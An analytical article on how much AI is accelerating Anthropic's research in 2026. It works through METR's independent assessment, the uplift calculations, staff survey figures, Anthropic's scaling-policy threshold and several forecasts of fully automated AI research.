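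Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, based on August data, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

This share is hard to convert into a speed-up. If the work that Claude leads took no human time and people did the rest at their old pace, the labour uplift would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35x. The true uplift could be higher because people also use Claude for work they lead themselves. It could be lower if supervising Claude takes a lot of time or if Claude leads many projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

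Anthropic's public August Risk Report said that AI was making its research significantly faster overall, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

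METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

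In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other objections, METR said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of the research.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks, reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the card's estimate was at least 1.5x. The card for a later model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave an estimate of 1.7x.

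### METR's assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR published the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

The evaluators held about 15 interviews with key staff. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and excluded some topics from the interviews.

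Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes further limits on METR's work. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

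Most of the METR staff who worked on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased them toward finding one.

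The main published evidence is the AECI. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The evaluators got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways. They got 1.4 when they included models from all developers.

METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

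Anthropic's recent growth is about twice METR's baseline rate, which is more striking because that baseline already includes most of an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that reasoning models had sped up progress in 2024, and METR's baseline starts in March of that year.

METR's estimate is 1.9x, compared with 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 card, because METR added new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the next in August or September, and the last in September or October.

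They also help distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. If Anthropic's old trend was 13.6 points a year, a year at 1.9 times that rate would put it about 12 points above the old trend line. The Mythos Preview jump accounts for about half of that. The scores of the later internal models are hard to explain without further gains.

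### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted a full version of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

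Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

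The redacted evidence persuaded most of METR's team, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would persuade them. METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. The hidden case may still be stronger than the public one, as some readers have inferred from the redactions.

### What a 1.9x acceleration would mean for effective compute

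The AECI does not measure effective compute directly. If its scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as the relation fitted to the ECI assumes, growth in the index and growth in effective compute speed up by the same factor. The table applies METR's figures to the 15x baseline, with training compute growing 5x a year throughout. The last column uses the square-root formula and assumes AI labour caused all of the acceleration.

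| Basis of the estimate | Overall rate compared with before | Effective compute | Software progress compared with before | Labour uplift needed at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest result across analysis choices | 1.1 times | 20x a year | 1.2 times | 1.6x |
| All developers' models | 1.4 times | 44x a year | 2.0 times | 3.9x |
| Bottom of the 95% interval | 1.5 times | 58x a year | 2.2 times | 5.0x |
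| Central estimate | 1.9 times | 170x a year | 3.2 times | 10x |
| Top of the 95% interval | 2.8 times | 2,000x a year | 5.4 times | 30x |

A fairly ordinary range of statistical uncertainty is therefore consistent with anything from AI that serves as a useful set of coding tools to AI that does nearly all of the research. Even the top of the interval falls slightly short of METR's definition of a sudden acceleration, which requires three times the earlier rate for two years.

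### Is AI the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is important evidence that unusually large training runs do not explain all of the year's acceleration, although the figures behind it are not public.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. If 80% of the extra growth comes from AI, then AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, compared with 1.9 times from all causes.

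Part of the argument is that other explanations fall short. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that more hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it has lasted this long. This is convincing for hiring, because under the square-root formula Anthropic would have needed at least ten times as many researchers as its usual growth would have given it.

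The argument is weaker for a breakthrough. Reasoning models show that one discovery can keep progress above trend for well over a year while developers scale it up. If Anthropic found something similar in late 2025, it could still be benefiting in October 2026. METR's data on algorithmic efficiency may rule this out, but Anthropic redacted those estimates.

Extra compute for experiments could also have caused the acceleration, and the finding about training compute does not rule it out. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing 4x a year. But experiment compute alone would have to rise to about ten times its usual level to produce a 1.9x acceleration. Doubling it would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Faster spending could therefore have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main cause unless Anthropic also moved a large share of its chips into experiments.

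Anthropic's researchers also told the evaluators that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. This fits the 26% figure. Claude leads a minority of the work, so most of any large labour uplift would have to come from its help with the rest.

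METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it is not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### From 2x progress to a 10x labour uplift

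If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the labour uplift at Anthropic is now about 10x. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Since growth in training compute has not sped up, she reasons, better algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. If software normally supplies a share w of progress, then:

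software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1)/w

For the overall pace of progress to double, software has to progress 2.5 times as fast if w, its share of progress, is two-thirds, and 3 times as fast if w is a half. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. On the 15x baseline, where software supplies only about 40% of progress, it has to progress 3.5 times as fast.

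She then applies the square-root formula, so 2x to 3x for software becomes 4x to 9x for labour.

That would be enough to start the acceleration. To keep it going as improvements get harder to find, AI has to supply more and more of the effort, because Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate. Cotra suggests that the necessary uplift may be around 10x after several months of faster progress. She calls this very uncertain and says substantially more or less is plausible.

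This last step could have a much larger effect than her estimate suggests. Suppose software progresses 2.5 times as fast as its 3x trend for six months. Algorithmic efficiency would then be about 2.3 times what it would otherwise have been. If r is 1, keeping up that pace would take 2.3 times as much research effort as at the start. With experiment compute on its usual path, all the extra effort would have to come from labour, so the uplift would need to rise from about 6x to 33x. If r is 2, it would need to rise only to 14x.

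An uplift of 33x seems implausible when people still lead most of the work. So if r is about 1, AI has probably either caused a 2x acceleration for only a month or two, or caused less than a doubling. METR's view that AI's share grew over the year fits the first possibility.

The first step has a similar problem. Cotra calculates what would follow if AI alone had doubled the pace of progress, but METR attributes only about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and the starting uplift on the 15x baseline falls from 12x to about 9x. If the true acceleration is 1.4x, METR's figure for all developers, and 80% of it comes from AI, the starting uplift falls to about 3x.

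### What staff report

Anthropic staff give a figure close to Cotra's. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Staff had reported a figure of about 4 times for Mythos Preview.

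The table converts these answers into rates of overall progress with the same formula as before, ignoring the extra labour needed as improvements get harder to find.

| Most capable model in use | Self-reported uplift | Overall rate this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4x | 1.4 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 6x | 1.6 times |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | about 12x | 2.0 times |

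Only the last figure would produce a doubling. METR's 1.9x covers the whole period since October 2025, and staff had weaker models for most of that time. If the self-reports are accurate, AI explains only part of that year's acceleration, and something else must have contributed in the earlier months. The close match between 10x and 12x holds at most for October.

There are also good reasons to doubt the answers themselves. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. METR had made similar criticisms of an earlier Anthropic survey in its May review. It objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and cited past research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions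 are hard to get.

Estimates of the gains from AI can depend heavily on whether a survey asks about speed or value. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, technical workers reported a median gain of 3x in the speed of their work but only 1.4x to 2x in its value. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed when they reported 12x, and the same ratio applied to them, their gain in value would be only about 6x to 8x.

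Survey respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Their answers were mostly consistent with one another, but METR saw tentative reasons to think the figures were too high, including lower answers from its own staff.

If doubling progress required an uplift of about 40x, as Anthropic's earlier statement implied, even a true 12x uplift would be far too little. METR's results give some support to Redwood Research's view that 40x was much too high.

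The self-reports are therefore better evidence that the uplift is rising than of how large it is. If staff exaggerated by the same factor each time, they would still be right that the gain doubled between the summer and October. But this comparison is shaky too, because the polls were informal and may have covered different people or used different questions each time.

### One company or the whole frontier

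METR studied only Anthropic, and the acceleration looks smaller elsewhere. Epoch AI's public index shows no similar acceleration and was still rising by 14 points a year in early November.

One reason for the difference may be that Anthropic was catching up. OpenAI held the record on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and Anthropic took it with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A company that catches up with the leader improves faster than the frontier. If Anthropic started four points behind and caught up within a year, its score would rise about 18 points while the frontier rose 14, or 1.3 times as fast, even if research had not sped up.

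Catching up cannot explain all of the acceleration, since METR still found a 1.4x acceleration when it included all developers' models, though some analysis choices would bring its estimates close to 1. Epoch AI's index also leaves out the unreleased models that Anthropic trained between the summer and October. If the acceleration is mainly recent, it would appear in those models before it could appear in any public score.

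METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. The AECI relies on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and many of its benchmarks are close to saturation. METR lists the focus on well-specified tasks as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast.

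The error could also be in the other direction. Some of Anthropic's growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and more automation could raise them again. The AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The most direct evidence from another laboratory, OpenAI, is less dramatic. Naam sees no clear improvement in the length of research tasks that its models can complete without help, which is still only about 15 minutes at 80% reliability. He argues that this figure should be rising quickly if AI were rapidly taking over research.

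But a flat result on tasks that models do unaided does not rule out large gains from assisting people, which Anthropic's researchers say is the source of most of their speed-up. A model that needs a short correction every 15 minutes could still save a researcher most of the day. A model that misses the reliability standard can also help, since a researcher can discard its failed attempts if checking them is quick. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against fully automated research than against a 2x acceleration in which people still direct the work.

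It also comes from a different company. OpenAI says that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but METR has not published a comparable assessment of how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research. Without one, nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether Anthropic is unusual.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets its threshold at a doubling in the pace of overall progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The company can meet this threshold by either observing or expecting that pace, which explains why its statements in early November seem to conflict. In an amended prospectus for its planned share offering, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After METR published its assessment on 5 November, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 9 November,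 the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". According to Zinner, Anthropic announced the next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models".

METR's central estimate of 1.9x is just below the required doubling, and METR uses a different baseline from the policy's. Its assessment could therefore support either answer on whether the current pace meets the requirement. Anthropic's determination also uses the company's own forecast, which is based partly on internal evidence that outsiders cannot see.

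Rodriguez writes that by the time the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks", along with new security measures and an account of its status under the policy.

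## How likely do forecasters think it is?

In a small survey published in August 2025, the median forecaster put the chance of a threefold acceleration in effective compute growth before 2029 at 20% or 8%, depending on the group. Several forecasters have since become much more confident that AI will soon take over AI research. But most of their forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of skill, not how fast effective compute will grow.

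### The 2025 pilot survey

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records in general forecasting competitions. Their main question, which used METR's definition of an acceleration, was how likely effective compute was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

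The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much, and that post-training was the part of AI development most likely to accelerate. METR noted that even maintaining the existing pace required potentially unsustainable investment.

Participants also estimated the probability of a tripling if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%, which shrank the gap between them from 12 points to 2.5. This suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would become that capable in time.

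The experts' median hardly moved, which is odd because a single person could consistently give both answers only if they were almost sure that AI would succeed at such projects, or if they thought the acceleration barely depended on it. Group medians don't have to be consistent, because a different person can be in the middle on each question.

The groups disagreed again under a stronger condition, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the surveyed experts thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

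AI success on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long machine-learning tasks, would have changed few participants' minds. Many already expected AI to exceed human performance on it by 2027. One expected developers to train for such tests, perhaps unintentionally, without giving their models broader skills. Another thought speeding up research depends on novelty and open-ended planning, which the benchmark measures poorly.

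METR describes the results as only suggestive. The experts were not a representative sample of the field, and participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. Some also seem to have interpreted the question differently than METR intended. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but the superforecasters were split on this. Those who assumed it may have given too little weight to other causes of acceleration, such as a very large one-off gain from a new training method.

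### Forecasts from the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on a simulation of AI research. Some of its members led the writing of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, which speeds up experiments, but people still choose which ones to run. The stage ends with an "Automated Coder", which can replace a project's entire coding staff. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. Once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it is a "Superhuman AI Researcher" and people are no longer needed. In the third, AI improves itself.

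The speed-up at each stage depends on the model's settings. Automating coding helps less if a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back. In the third stage, better taste alone can keep progress accelerating only if it improves fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. With the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production.

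The first stage originally relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) introduced a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

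The date depends heavily on the starting uplift. It would be autumn 2027 with an uplift of 4x, the figure from an Anthropic staff survey, and spring 2030 with 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

The forecasters' estimates changed substantially within a year. In December 2025 they pushed back their estimates for full coding automation by three to five years, mostly because of changes to their forecasting model rather than new evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2070.

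### Revisions after November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress was running at about twice its earlier rate, which surprised the AI Futures forecasters. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the forecast chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

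All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development by a substantial amount. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They estimated the date in several ways. Most of the simple extrapolations gave dates in the second half of 2027, but one based on self-reported labour uplift gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of the full model that matched a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026, the median was February 2027.

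The February date looks too early. In the typical matching run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, but Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was still mainly assisting people. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2x in May.

Several of these methods also share METR's estimate as an input, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that speedup, its contribution would be only 1.24x, which would have been much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions.

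Cotra also moved her forecast earlier. She calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

### Comparing forecasts of different events

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave one of the boldest forecasts. According to The Decoder, he put the chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

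A month earlier, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 a little below 30%, up from around 15% (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt 2026). He warned that his guesses were unstable. He had become more optimistic about AI's ability to do large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. In the same Redwood Research post, he predicted that training compute would increase substantially in 2026, with large returns.

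| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR pilot, experts | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years, before 2029 | 20% |
| METR pilot, superforecasters | August 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 | just under 30% |
| Clark | May 2026 | An AI builds its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 | about 60% |
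| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AI makes human AI researchers obsolete before 2029 | 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI makes human AI researchers obsolete in 2027 | likely |

Only the pilot asked directly about growth in effective compute. Clark's 60% is for an AI building its successor, which could happen without a sudden acceleration if the AI worked no faster than people. Progress could also speed up sharply while people still direct the research, as METR believes has happened at Anthropic.

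The two kinds of forecast can be combined by multiplying the chance of full automation by the chance that a large acceleration follows. Davidson and Houlden's simulation of full automation gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress within one year. Multiplying this by Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of full automation gives roughly 18%, and using Clark's estimate instead gives roughly 36%. The chance of the pilot's event by this route would be lower, since automation that arrives late in 2028 leaves no time for two fast years before 2029. Partial automation or a new training method would add to the overall chance.

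The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also vary widely. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, and a combined forecast from forecasting sites that gave a 50% chance by 2030.

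### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Greenblatt reportedly expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. That range fits his private estimate that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast under Redwood Research's weights for labour and software.

If AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast by October, his range was much too low for that company. But his range could still be right if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range. It could also be more accurate as an average for the year, because METR thinks AI's contribution grew over time.

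Forecasters have done well at predicting benchmark scores when trends continued. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, predicted AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, and the best model scored 1.13. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They did worse on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

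In this survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 made short-term forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected it later, so the results do little to show which group is right about the longer term. The survey also doesn't show whether forecasters can anticipate a break in the trend, because the ECI grew at a steady pace during 2025.

Until recently, AI progress was slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and by August it was 70% to 90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both comparisons could be correct, because the earlier figures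 combine many kinds of progress.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported that year would be 24 hours. Within weeks, she thought her expectations for software engineering had been much too conservative.

Some forecasts pointed to a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The ECI showed no slowdown by early November, but the prediction also covers 2027.

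Naam thinks the more aggressive forecasts are already failing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that are tidier than real work. His critique uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

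### Why a doubling at Anthropic does not settle the question

The pilot's question requires six years of progress in two, and METR's assessment of Anthropic covers a little over one year. If the two-year period began in October 2025 and the first year brought 1.9 years of progress, the second would have to bring 4.1. If the first year instead matched METR's estimate for all developers' models, 1.4x, the second would have to bring 4.6. The last two-year period that could count covers 2027 and 2028. Progress in that period would be just enough if its pace rose steadily from twice the old rate at the start of 2027 to four times the old rate at the end of 2028.

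Some of Anthropic's growth may also have come from catching up with rivals rather than advancing the frontier. Once the company leads, its pace becomes the frontier's pace, so a lasting doubling of that pace would matter more from now on than it did in late 2025.

The choice of baseline has the opposite effect, because a doubling on METR's baseline could be close to a tripling on the pilot's. The pilot compares growth with 2018 to 2024, before reasoning models, while METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024. The record ECI score rose about 8.3 points a year before April 2024. Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, multiplied by 1.9, gives about 26 points a year, or about three times the older rate. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic's index may use a different scale and the ECI goes back only to December 2021.

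The frontier as a whole is further away. The record was still rising by 14 ECI points a year in early November, while three times the older rate would be about 25. A rough conversion from growth of 15x a year in effective compute gives about 33 instead. Even a higher ECI rate would not automatically resolve the question, because the pilot's hypothetical panel would also weigh evidence other than benchmark scores.
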